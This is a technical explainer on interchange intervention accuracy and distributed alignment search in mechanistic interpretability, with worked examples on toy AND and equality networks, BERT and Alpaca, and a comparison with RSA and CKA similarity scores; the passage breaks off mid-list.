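# Interchange intervention accuracy and learned linear alignment between the activations of two neural networks

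## Activations, causal variables and what it means for two networks to share one

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well a simple description of a computation fits what happens inside a neural network. An experimenter copies part of the network's internal activity from one input into the processing of another, and counts how often the output matches the description's prediction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks in terms of algorithms a person can follow. Researchers first applied it to single networks. A later extension learns linear maps for two networks at once, so that an experimenter can copy a value, such as a running count, from one into the other. If the second network then continues correctly from that value, this is some evidence that the two share a step of the computation, even if their architectures differ.

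Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace the arithmetic behind every output, and can measure and change each number in it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But the arithmetic alone does not reveal the principles behind the network's behaviour.

### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer typically multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input.

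"Position" matters for networks that read sequences. A recurrent network reads one token (a word or symbol) at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each step: hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ), where xₜ is the current token and g is the learned update. Everything the network retains about earlier tokens has to pass through that state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are common designs of this type. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes a vector at every position, and its attention mechanism lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones. Each layer adds its result to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. So a recurrent network that counts must carry the count in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can recompute it from the earlier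 positions.

An activation made of two numbers is a point on a sheet of graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The small networks in this literature often have 128 numbers per activation, and the same geometry applies. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a straight line on the sheet. A linear map multiplies every arrow by a matrix, which can stretch, shear, turn or flatten the sheet. An orthogonal matrix Q can only turn the sheet about the origin (a rotation) or flip it over (a reflection), so it preserves all lengths and angles. It satisfies QᵀQ = I, so after Q converts a vector to new coordinates, Qᵀ recovers the original exactly.

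*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy network to show why rotating activations can be useful. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input point rotated by 20 degrees, so the input (1, 0) produces the activation (0.94, 0.34) and the input (0, 1) produces (−0.34, 0.94). The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and answers True if the result is positive, which happens only for (1, 1). Because each neuron mixes both inputs, an experimenter who looked for one input in each neuron would conclude that the network does not keep them apart. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the first input as the first coordinate and the second input as the second, which shows that the network holds the two values in separate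 subspaces that don't line up with individual neurons.

Trained networks show the same pattern. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that content and style occupy separable linear subspaces in vision models, even though overlapping groups of neurons encode them.

### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. The standard example is an equality task whose input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is True if the two objects in each pair are the same in both pairs or different in both pairs, and False otherwise. For example, (triangle, square, triangle, square) is True, and (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) is False.

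The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables, "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal", and an output that compares them. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream. In the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so the answer is False. If we force the left-equality variable to False without changing the four objects, both intermediate variables are False, so they agree and the answer becomes True. No ordinary input could produce this combination of objects and variable values, since two pentagons are always equal. Interventions can therefore distinguish what the answer depends on from what only tends to correlate with it.

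Which causal model a network follows cannot be determined from its correct answers alone. Geiger and colleagues consider two alternatives to the two-equalities model that also solve the equality task perfectly. One computes left equality as its only intermediate variable and does the rest in the last step. The other has the identity of the first object as its only intermediate variable and does all the comparing in the last step. A network built on the two-equalities model and one built on the first-object model would give the same answer to every input.

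We run both networks on (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and replace each one's intermediate value with the value it would have on an input that begins (triangle, triangle). In the two-equalities network, left equality is still True, so the answer stays False. In the first-object network, the first object is now a triangle, which doesn't match the pentagon in second place. Both pairs are now unequal, so the answer changes to True. Replacing a value with one from another input is called an interchange intervention, and here it distinguishes two networks that can't be told apart by their ordinary outputs.

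Networks with identical outputs can also differ more harmlessly, by holding the same quantities in different coordinates. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for networks with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ transforms every hidden activation by Q but leaves every output unchanged. The full set of solutions allows even more variation in the hidden activations. For one task, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden activations of the items trace the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed the task optimally.

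A good comparison of two networks therefore has to detect differences in their computational steps while ignoring differences in coordinates. These requirements conflict because a map flexible enough to undo any difference in coordinates may also hide a real difference in the computation.

### Decoding, use and exchange

When researchers say that a network represents a variable, they may mean different things, which require different evidence. They may mean that an observer can decode the variable from the activations, or that the network uses it to produce its output. When they say this of two networks, they may be making the stronger claim that both use the variable in forms that an experimenter can swap between them.

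Decoding a variable from activations needs only a probe, which *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) describes as a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations from a frozen network. If the probe predicts the variable well, the activations very likely contain information about it, but the network may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from a recurrent network at well above chance, even though the property was random noise with respect to the main task. When the experimenters shrank the network, the probes' accuracy fell while the network's accuracy on the main task held steady, which suggests that the larger networks had encoded information that the task did not require.

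The AND network illustrates the gap. The first neuron minus the second is below −0.3 exactly when the second input is 1, so a probe could read the second input from this difference without error. But the network's answer depends only on the sum of the neurons, so an experimenter could set the difference to any value, holding the sum fixed, without changing any answer. The network does use its second input, but not through the direction this probe reads. Directions along which changes never affect the output make up the behavioural null space, and they cause problems for several methods of comparing networks.

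To show that a network uses information in its activations, an experimenter has to change them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the main task. Another approach, activation patching, replaces an activation with one saved from a different run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with three runs of a language model. The experimenter saves the activations from a first run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the experimenter repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda list causal tracing and interchange intervention among the method's other names.

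A successful patch of this kind shows where relevant information is located, but not what that information is. The patched component might have carried the identity of the landmark, the name of the city or the country. To decide between these, the experimenter needs a causal model that makes a definite prediction for each swap, and enough swaps where these possibilities would lead to different answers.

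For two networks to exchange values of a variable, it isn't enough that each one uses it. Suppose two networks both use a count from 1 to 20, but one stores it as distance along a straight line and the other as a position around a circle. Interventions inside each network would confirm that it uses the count. But no rotation can turn a straight line into a circle, so a value taken from the first network and rotated into the second would usually land on a point that represents no number there. A map that could bend the line would do better. Whether two networks "share" a variable therefore always depends on which family of maps the experimenter allows. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) requires an invertible map, so that it works in both directions, and judges its success at least partly by how the networks behave afterwards. In practice, Grant restricts the maps to orthogonal matrices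 with a single scaling factor, which would rule out mapping the line to the circle.

### Similarity scores without intervention

Much work on comparing networks involves no intervention. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for example, measures how far apart each network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a set. Grant's version takes 1,000 activations from each network, fills a 1,000 by 1,000 table with one minus the cosine of the angle between each pair, and computes the rank correlation between the two networks' tables. The networks' activations can have different numbers of dimensions because RSA compares only the tables.

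Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables of pairwise similarities, K and L, one for each network. It first centres each table by subtracting row and column averages. This is equivalent to multiplying the table on both sides by H = I − J/N, where N is the number of activations and J is a matrix of ones. CKA then measures the overlap, HSIC(K, L) = trace(KHLH)/(N − 1)², and divides it by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)). The result is 1 when the centred tables are proportional.

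Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so rotating a network's activations does not change tables built from these quantities. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, note that such a rotation changes the individual values but not this geometry, and that quite different computations can produce similar geometry. Insensitivity to rotation is desirable in a comparison, but the tables record only how the activations are arranged, not which parts of them the later layers read.

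Suppose a second network has the same two hidden neurons as the AND network, but its output depends on their difference instead of their sum. RSA and CKA both return a perfect score for the hidden layer because the activations are identical, even though the direction that determines each network's output has no effect on the other's. Conversely, stretching the AND network's activations tenfold along its unused direction changes the angles between them, which can lower the similarity score even though every output stays the same.

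Braun and colleagues prove that such dissociations are general in two-layer linear networks, and their simulations show them in nonlinear networks too. But they also find that if training favours solutions with the smallest weights, the task and data uniquely determine the table of similarities. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights also have to adopt task-specific representations of this kind, whereas networks can tolerate noise in their inputs or generalise well without them. A high similarity score between two trained networks may therefore reflect shared computational pressures.

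*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues for a tighter link, in which representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. This guarantee depends on a demanding definition of representational similarity as functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the whole input. A high RSA or CKA score does not establish similarity in this sense. Even when two networks preserve the same information, their later layers may use different parts of it, so the argument is more about what someone could decode than about what either network uses.

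Grant compares trained GRUs and two-layer transformers on the task of reading a series of tokens and then producing the same number of responses. Both learned it almost perfectly, but earlier work had found that the transformers recompute the relevant number at each step, whereas a GRU carries it forward in its hidden state. As one would expect, exchanging hidden states between the two types of network transferred behaviour poorly. Grant thinks the RSA and CKA values may overestimate the similarity of the two types.

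The opposite disagreement occurred at the input layer of two GRUs trained from different random starting points, where exchange worked well but RSA was low. Part of this gap came from the choice of statistic, because an ordinary Pearson correlation between the same tables was close to its maximum. The "overestimate" for the GRUs and transformers likewise concerns only how well activations can be exchanged. A reader could still accept the RSA and CKA values as measures of whether the two sets of activations have a similar arrangement.

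## Interchange interventions and how their accuracy is scored

RSA and CKA only compare activations. An interchange intervention changes one and checks the resulting output against a prediction that the experimenter made beforehand.

### One swap, step by step

The AND network from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. For inputs x₁ and x₂, its two neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

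h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and the network answers True if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. The causal model has one variable for each input and returns True if both are 1. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, the test goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the source input and store its activation, (0.60, 1.28).
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the same layer, which gives (−0.34, 0.94).
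3. Overwrite h₁ with the stored value and leave h₂ alone. The activation is now (0.60, 0.94).
4. Let the network finish. The sum is 1.54, below the threshold, so it answers False.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model. The first variable takes the source's value, 1, and the second keeps the base's value, also 1, so the counterfactual label is True.
6. Compare the two answers. They differ, so the swap fails.

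In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues use this swap as their counterexample. The network answers all four inputs correctly but does not follow the causal model under this alignment. The source's h₁ is 0.60 rather than 0.94 because the source's second input is 1. In an ordinary run on (1, 1), h₂ gains 0.34 from the first input, which makes up the difference. The base's h₂ lacks this gain because the base's first input is 0.

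The steps are the same in larger networks, but what a swap replaces depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, overwriting the entire hidden state after some token replaces everything the network has retained so far, and the network then processes the rest of the base input from the new state. In a transformer, the experimenter usually overwrites the vector at one position and layer, so later layers can still use the base's activations at all the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the activations at either word alone at an early layer changed a language model's output about half as much as patching the whole layer. A weak effect at one position may therefore mean only that the same information is available elsewhere.

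### From single swaps to a score

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions to test whether parts of a network have the causal role of variables in a causal model. It reported partial success as the size of a clique, a set of inputs among which every swap succeeds. Later the same year, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a simpler score, the proportion of swaps that succeed:

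IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[ κ(N(b; Z ← Z(s))) = C(b; V ← V(s)) ]

Here b and s run over all inputs in the set X. N(b; Z ← Z(s)) is the network's output on the base b when we set Z, a part of its activation, to the value Z has on the source s. C(b; V ← V(s)) is the counterfactual label, which is the causal model's output on b after the same swap on its variable V. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable class, and 1[…] is 1 if that answer matches the counterfactual label and 0 otherwise.

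If IIA is 1 over every pair, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to that variable and that alignment. Checking every pair is rarely possible, so experimenters usually estimate IIA from a random sample. Even the equality task with three shapes has 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs, and exchanging both equality variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations.

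*Causal Abstraction* replaces the uniform average with an average over any probability distribution of swaps that the experimenter chooses. Geiger and colleagues show there that IIA is a special case of approximate causal abstraction, a family of measures defined by a way to compare the two models' results, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the comparisons. IIA scores each comparison as match or no match and takes the mean. Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed taking the largest discrepancy instead, which would give the AND network the worst possible result because of one failed swap.

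If the distribution contains only swaps in which base and source are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. Each swap puts back the value that was already there, so the network gives its usual answer, and the counterfactual label is the correct answer. A sample of all ordered pairs always includes some of these swaps, which add no information beyond the network's ordinary outputs.

A perfect score covers only interchange interventions, which set a variable to values that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, therefore class them as weaker than interventions that can set the variable to any value. More than one causal model can also get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then searched all its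 subsets of neurons for two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, each in several subsets.

### All sixteen swaps in the AND network

The AND network has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen ordered pairs of base and source inputs. The figures in the rest of this example are hand calculations from the published weights, not results from *Finding Alignments*. Each cell below shows h₁ + h₂, with h₁ taken from the source and h₂ from the base.

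| Base input | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1) | 0.94 | 1.88 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 2.22 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

The counterfactual label is True when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. This holds for the four cells that combine source (1, 0) or (1, 1) with base (0, 1) or (1, 1). Three of these four sums exceed 1.8, but the fourth is 1.54, which is below the threshold, so that swap fails. The other twelve sums are correctly below the threshold. Fifteen of the sixteen swaps therefore succeed, and IIA is 94%.

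That sounds close to perfect, but twelve of the sixteen labels are False, so a device that always answered False would score 75%. Leaving the network alone and making no swap at all would also score 75%, because only four swaps should change the base's answer. Two of those have the base (0, 1), where the answer should become True, and two have the base (1, 1), where it should become False. The network gets three of the four right. An alignment that looks almost exact over all pairs therefore fails a quarter of the swaps that require a new answer. (Rotating the activations before the swap removes the failure.)

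The 2021 paper describes a similar AND network that has different weights but also answers every input correctly. Geiger and colleagues report its IIA as 81.25% (26 of 32 swaps), pooled over both variables. By the same hand calculation, always answering False would also score 75% on this network's swaps, and only half of the swaps that should change the answer succeed.

### Which pairs to count

The choice of pairs changes both the score and the baselines. The next table, again calculated by hand, shows results for the AND network under four choices of pairs. It also includes the alignment of the second input with h₂ and a crude alternative that copies both neurons from the source.

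| Swaps counted | First input in h₁ | Second input in h₂ | Always answer False | No swap | Copy both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 pairs | 94% | 94% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| True and False labels weighted equally | 88% | 88% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Only swaps that should change the answer | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Only base = source | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Chance-level IIA depends on the mix of labels. Geiger and colleagues balanced their datasets in *Finding Alignments* across two labels, so guessing scores about 0.50. On the equality task, the causal model whose only variable is the identity of the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer. These scores are no better than guessing, so they don't indicate partial success. On a task with twenty equally common answers, guessing would score 0.05, and an IIA of 0.50 would be well above chance.

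Equal weighting does not bring the no-swap baseline down to chance, because many labels still match the base input's original answer. To make the effect of the swap visible in behaviour, *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose counterfactual output differs from the original, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero.

Scoring only the swaps that should change the answer is a sensible precaution, but it can hide a different error. In the AND network, h₂ passes all four of these swaps. It fails only when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). The second input is 1 in both, so the answer should stay True, but it flips to False because h₂ also carries some information about the source's first input. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged test whether the aligned part carries other information like this. It seems best to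 keep both kinds of swap and report their results separately.

Copying both neurons is a useful comparison for the same reason. It makes the network give the source's own answer without isolating any variable, yet it scores 75% on the swaps that should change the answer, the same as h₁. It fails when the source's own answer differs from the counterfactual label, as with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0). The base and source are both False, but combining the source's first input with the base's second should give True. A test set needs such pairs to show that an alignment has separated one variable from the rest.

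Many experimenters also filter out inputs that the network answers wrongly. A network that makes mistakes without any intervention will probably make them after a swap too, so its accuracy limits its IIA. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, measured this effect for a causal model with variables for a left and a right boundary. The highest IIA over all layers and positions was 0.86, and it rose when the test included only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, where its accuracy was zero by construction, IIA dropped but stayed far above zero. The study suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these examples but narrowly misses the right output.

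But zero is the wrong baseline for that comparison if the task has only two answers. Suppose the correct answer is yes, the network wrongly outputs no, and the swap should turn yes into no. If the swap had no effect, the network would still output no, and this would count as a success. IIA on wrongly answered inputs can therefore be well above zero without any shared mechanism. The study also found that the layers and positions with high IIA were largely the same for these examples as in the main experiment, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

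Filtering also narrows the claim, because a high IIA on correctly answered inputs supports the causal model only as an account of how the network reaches correct answers, not of what happens when it makes errors.

A fixed neuron such as h₁ can be tested on old or new pairs, because the experimenter has fitted nothing to them, but a learned alignment map may fit peculiarities of its training pairs. The main results in *Finding Alignments* are IIA values on training data, each the best of three runs. Overfitting is unlikely to matter much for the equality task, because the map is a rotation of at most 32 dimensions, with fewer than 500 free parameters, fitted to 640,000 examples. It is a greater concern in the same paper's experiment on the language model BERT, where Geiger and colleagues fitted a rotation of 768 dimensions, with almost 300,000 free parameters, to 24,000 examples or fewer.

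Later studies often report scores on held-out pairs. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses 400. If the true success rate is 90%, the score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points with 400 independent swaps and 3 points with 100. Picking the best layer and position out of many tends to select ones that scored well by chance, so the experimenter should choose them using different pairs from those used for the final score.

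### What counts as a matching output

Experimenters usually score a language model by comparing only its most likely next token with the counterfactual label. This is adequate when one token determines the answer, but in the counting task from the previous section, the answer is a series of responses. If a swap sets the count to ten, the network should produce ten responses and then an end token. A network that stopped after nine would match nine of the eleven expected tokens, or 82%, despite the wrong count. If the entire sequence must match, this swap scores zero. This stricter rule suits a test of the count, but it also penalizes errors unrelated to the count. For example, a network that got each of the eleven tokens right 95% of the time, independently, would complete only 57% of sequences correctly.

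Wrong answers can also be informative. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* studies a language model that has to return the largest of several two-digit numbers. In one example, the original prompt contained 99 and 61, and an altered prompt contained 12 and 61. After the experimenters copied part of the activation at the first number from the original run into the altered run, the model answered 12, which is the maximum in neither prompt. A causal model with a variable for the first number's value would predict 99, so the swap would count as a failure, but a causal model with a variable for which number is larger would predict 12. The paper also has a separate category for answers that join the first digit of one candidate to the last digit of another. A score based only on the first digit could accept some of these as correct.

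Exact matching scores each output as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how close a wrong output was to the right one. In the 2021 AND network, one small training update raised IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing any weight by more than about 0.05, because several sums were already at or just below the threshold. The earlier failures were real, but the jump in IIA exaggerates how much the network changed.

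A common alternative is the log odds of the expected answer over the original one. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 1%, and a swap that should produce "are" changes these to 30% and 20%. The swap fails if it is scored by the most likely token, which is still "is". But the log odds of "are" over "is" rise from −4.1 to −0.4, which shows that the swap removed most of the model's preference for "is". Log odds can also favour the expected answer when the model would output neither word. For example, a swap could leave "are" at 5% and "is" at 4% while an unrelated word rises to 90%.

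Tanyel and Ayvaz count a swap as successful if it makes the source's label more probable than the base's, so this last case would succeed under their version of IIA. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses an odds measure that combines the rise in the source label's probability with the fall in the base label's. It also pairs the same sentences with unrelated labels, such as "dog" and "run" in place of a singular and a plural verb, to check that the swaps affect grammar specifically. A swap that had as large an effect on these labels' odds would not be evidence about grammatical number.

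IIA cannot exceed 100%, but log odds have no upper limit, so an experimenter needs another reference for a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, which involves no training. Learned swaps of only part of an activation often have a larger effect. In one experiment on sentiment, a single learned direction scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole activation scored 100%.

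In the AND network, copying part of the activation can have more effect than copying all of it. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying both neurons raises the sum by 0.68, but copying h₁ alone raises it by 1.28, because h₂ would have lowered it by 0.60. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts always add up, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remainder has the opposite effect. The larger effect is correct in the AND network, since the causal model's output here is True and copying both neurons gives False. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, however, the counterfactual label is the source's answer, and copying the whole activation just before the output reproduces the source's output exactly, so a larger effect than that isn't evidence of a better alignment. IIA often doesn't reveal the excess, because once copying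 the whole activation gives the expected answer, a larger change in the same direction leaves the score unchanged.

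## Distributed alignment search within one network

In the AND network, aligning the first input with h₁ failed on one swap in sixteen. Rotating the hidden activation before the swap removes this failure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a network whose internal coordinates are not known in advance.

### Swapping in rotated coordinates

Turning the AND network's hidden activation by −20 degrees recovers the inputs:

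y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂

The swap that failed had (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. In the new coordinates, their activations are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating this point back by 20 degrees gives the activation (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs True, as the causal model predicts.

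The other fifteen swaps succeed for the same reason. Swapping y₁ always produces the activation that the network computes for the input combining the source's first value with the base's second, and the network answers all four inputs correctly. The same holds for y₂ and the second input.

Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. For an activation of d numbers, the general formula is

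h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_base + D Q h_source]

Here h_base and h_source are the activations that the network computes on the base and source inputs, and h′ is the activation that replaces h_base. Q is the alignment map, an orthogonal d × d matrix that converts activations to the new coordinates, and Q⁻¹ converts them back. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate in the aligned subspace and a 0 for each of the others, and I is the identity matrix. So D Q h_source keeps the source's values inside the aligned subspace, and (I − D) Q h_base keeps the base's values everywhere else. In the AND network, the diagonal of D is (1, 0) for the first input. If Q is the identity, the formula simply copies neurons' values from the source to the base. To exchange several variables at once, the experimenter gives each one its own block of coordinates and its own source input.

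Because Q⁻¹ = Qᵀ for an orthogonal matrix, we can also write the formula as h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P = QᵀDQ projects onto the aligned subspace. Rotating the axes within that subspace does not change P, so DAS identifies a subspace, and the individual axes inside it have no special meaning. If the subspace is spanned by a single unit vector a, the swap adds a multiple of a to the base activation: h′ = h_base + (a · (h_source − h_base)) a. Boguraev and colleagues use this one-dimensional form.

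More than one subspace can give a perfect score. By hand calculation, all sixteen swaps in the AND network would succeed with the direction for the first input anywhere between about 14 and 23 degrees from the first neuron's axis, because each swap only has to put the sum on the correct side of the threshold.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, the experimenter has to search for Q. DAS does this by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, but it adjusts only the rotation.

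1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Generate counterfactual data. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the counterfactual label.
3. Choose a layer, a position and the number of coordinates for each causal variable.
4. Starting from some orthogonal matrix Q, make the swaps and let the network finish each run.
5. Measure how improbable the network considers the counterfactual labels, trace this error back through the frozen layers to Q, adjust Q slightly, and return to step 4.
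6. After training, measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

The usual measure of error in step 5 is the cross-entropy loss:

L(Q) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ* | bᵢ, h ← h′ᵢ)

The sum runs over n training examples, yᵢ* is the counterfactual label, and p is the probability that the network assigns to this label on the base input bᵢ when h′ᵢ replaces the original activation. IIA itself would be a poor training signal because a tiny rotation usually leaves every answer unchanged, which gives no information about which direction to rotate. The probabilities change smoothly, so the loss can fall before any answer changes.

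An ordinary gradient step would usually make Q non-orthogonal. To prevent this, Geiger and colleagues use a software routine that expresses Q in terms of parameters chosen so that any values they take yield an orthogonal matrix. They stress that this restricts the search to rotations and excludes rescaling. In principle, any invertible, differentiable map would fit the formula.

DAS removes the search over sets of neurons, but the experimenter still has to choose the layer, position and subspace size, typically by repeating the training for many combinations. The result also depends on the random matrix that training starts from, because gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is only locally optimal.

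### Equality in a small network

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task with two pairs of objects. They represented each object by a random vector and trained three-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy, including on objects that were not in the training data. They then used DAS to search the networks for the variables of each candidate causal model. The DAS scores in this table are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable.

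| Causal model and search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First object only, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, nearest neuron-aligned map | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

These are training-set scores (the best of three runs for DAS), and guessing would score about 0.50.

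The perfect score at layer 1 supports the two-equalities model. Smaller blocks also scored well, reaching 0.88 with one coordinate for each equality and 0.97 with two. The fall to chance at layer 3 is consistent with the model, because the network may have combined the two equalities into the final answer by then. A layer that held only this answer would give an IIA of about 0.50, since knowing whether the source and base are True or False does not determine whether the source's left equality has the same truth value as the base's right equality.

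The comparison with neurons is less decisive than the gap between 1.00 and 0.60 suggests. The "brute-force" search covered only windows of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. For 32 neurons, it tested 32 windows in 31 seconds. At that speed, testing all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 of the 32 neurons would take around 19 years, compared with 502 seconds for DAS. Geiger and colleagues also rounded the learned rotation to the nearest neuron-aligned map. They repeatedly picked the largest remaining entry of the matrix, rounded it to 1 or −1 and struck out its row and column, until each new coordinate matched one neuron. This map scored 0.73, so the learned subspaces cannot be rounded to sets of neurons without a large loss, though a better set of neurons might still exist.

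A low DAS score can reflect a failed search, as two results in the table illustrate. The training data for the two-equalities model included swaps of one equality alone, so a rotation that scored 1.00 on that model must have handled left equality almost perfectly. Yet DAS reached only 0.90 when it searched for left equality alone with a block of the same size. If the frozen network was the same in both cases, as seems likely, gradient descent missed a better alignment.

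### Entailment in BERT

The other experiment used BERT, an early transformer language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the model reverses the entailment relation.

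After further training on the task, BERT solved it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to the vector at the position BERT uses for classification. IIA was 1.00 at layer 9 of 12, with 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable, and lower at layer 7 (0.67) and layer 11 (0.86). The nearest neuron-aligned map scored 0.51. The published brute-force scores match those for the equality task in every cell, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used for comparison here.

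A perfect score for the entailment variable does not prove that BERT has worked out the relation between the words by layer 9, because the block could hold the two words instead. Suppose the base compares "taxi" with "car" and the source compares "animal" with "dog". If the block holds the words, exchanging it replaces both, and the later layers then compute that "animal" does not entail "dog". The output is the same as if the block had held a single value for "does not entail", so swapping the whole block cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

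Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one within the aligned subspace to find half of the block that held the identity of a single word. This succeeded on 97% to 98% of swaps. When they used the same procedure to look for the identity of the first object in the left-equality block, it succeeded on 50% to 51%. They conclude that the equality network had computed an abstract relation, whereas BERT's "entailment" variable was a data structure that contained both words.

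A hint of this was already visible in the main scores. A causal model whose only variable was the identity of one word scored 0.93 to 0.96 at layer 9, almost as high as the entailment model, whereas the corresponding model in the equality task had scored at chance.

The evidence for the split may have a gap, however. Geiger and colleagues chose each replacement word to be a broader or narrower term than the word in the premise, because the correct label for an arbitrary pair such as "car" and "tree" would be unclear. The published description does not specify whether the source sentences contained that same premise word. If they did, the source's entailment relation would always equal the counterfactual one, and exchanging a single value for entailment would pass the test too. The failure to split equality is also inconclusive because the search can miss a split that exists, although the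 score stayed at chance in all six settings.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Trying every subspace size is feasible for 16 neurons but not for a large language model. *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the ones and zeros in D with a mask whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the k-th coordinate, the mask of variable j is

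M_j(k) = σ((k − b_j)/β) · σ((b_{j+1} − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The numbers b_j and b_{j+1} are learned boundaries of the variable's block, and β, the temperature, sets how blurred they are. If a block runs from 0 to 100 and β is 10, the mask is about 0.73 at coordinate 90 and 0.27 at coordinate 110, so a swap mixes the base's and source's values at both. Gradient descent can then move the boundary, because a small shift changes the mixture slightly. Training gradually lowers β, and with β = 1 the same two values are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, the experimenters round the mask so that each coordinate comes entirely from the base or entirely from the source.

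They tested the method on Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers. The prompt asked whether a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Four causal models all solve the task. They differ in what they compute along the way:

- whether the price is above the lower bound
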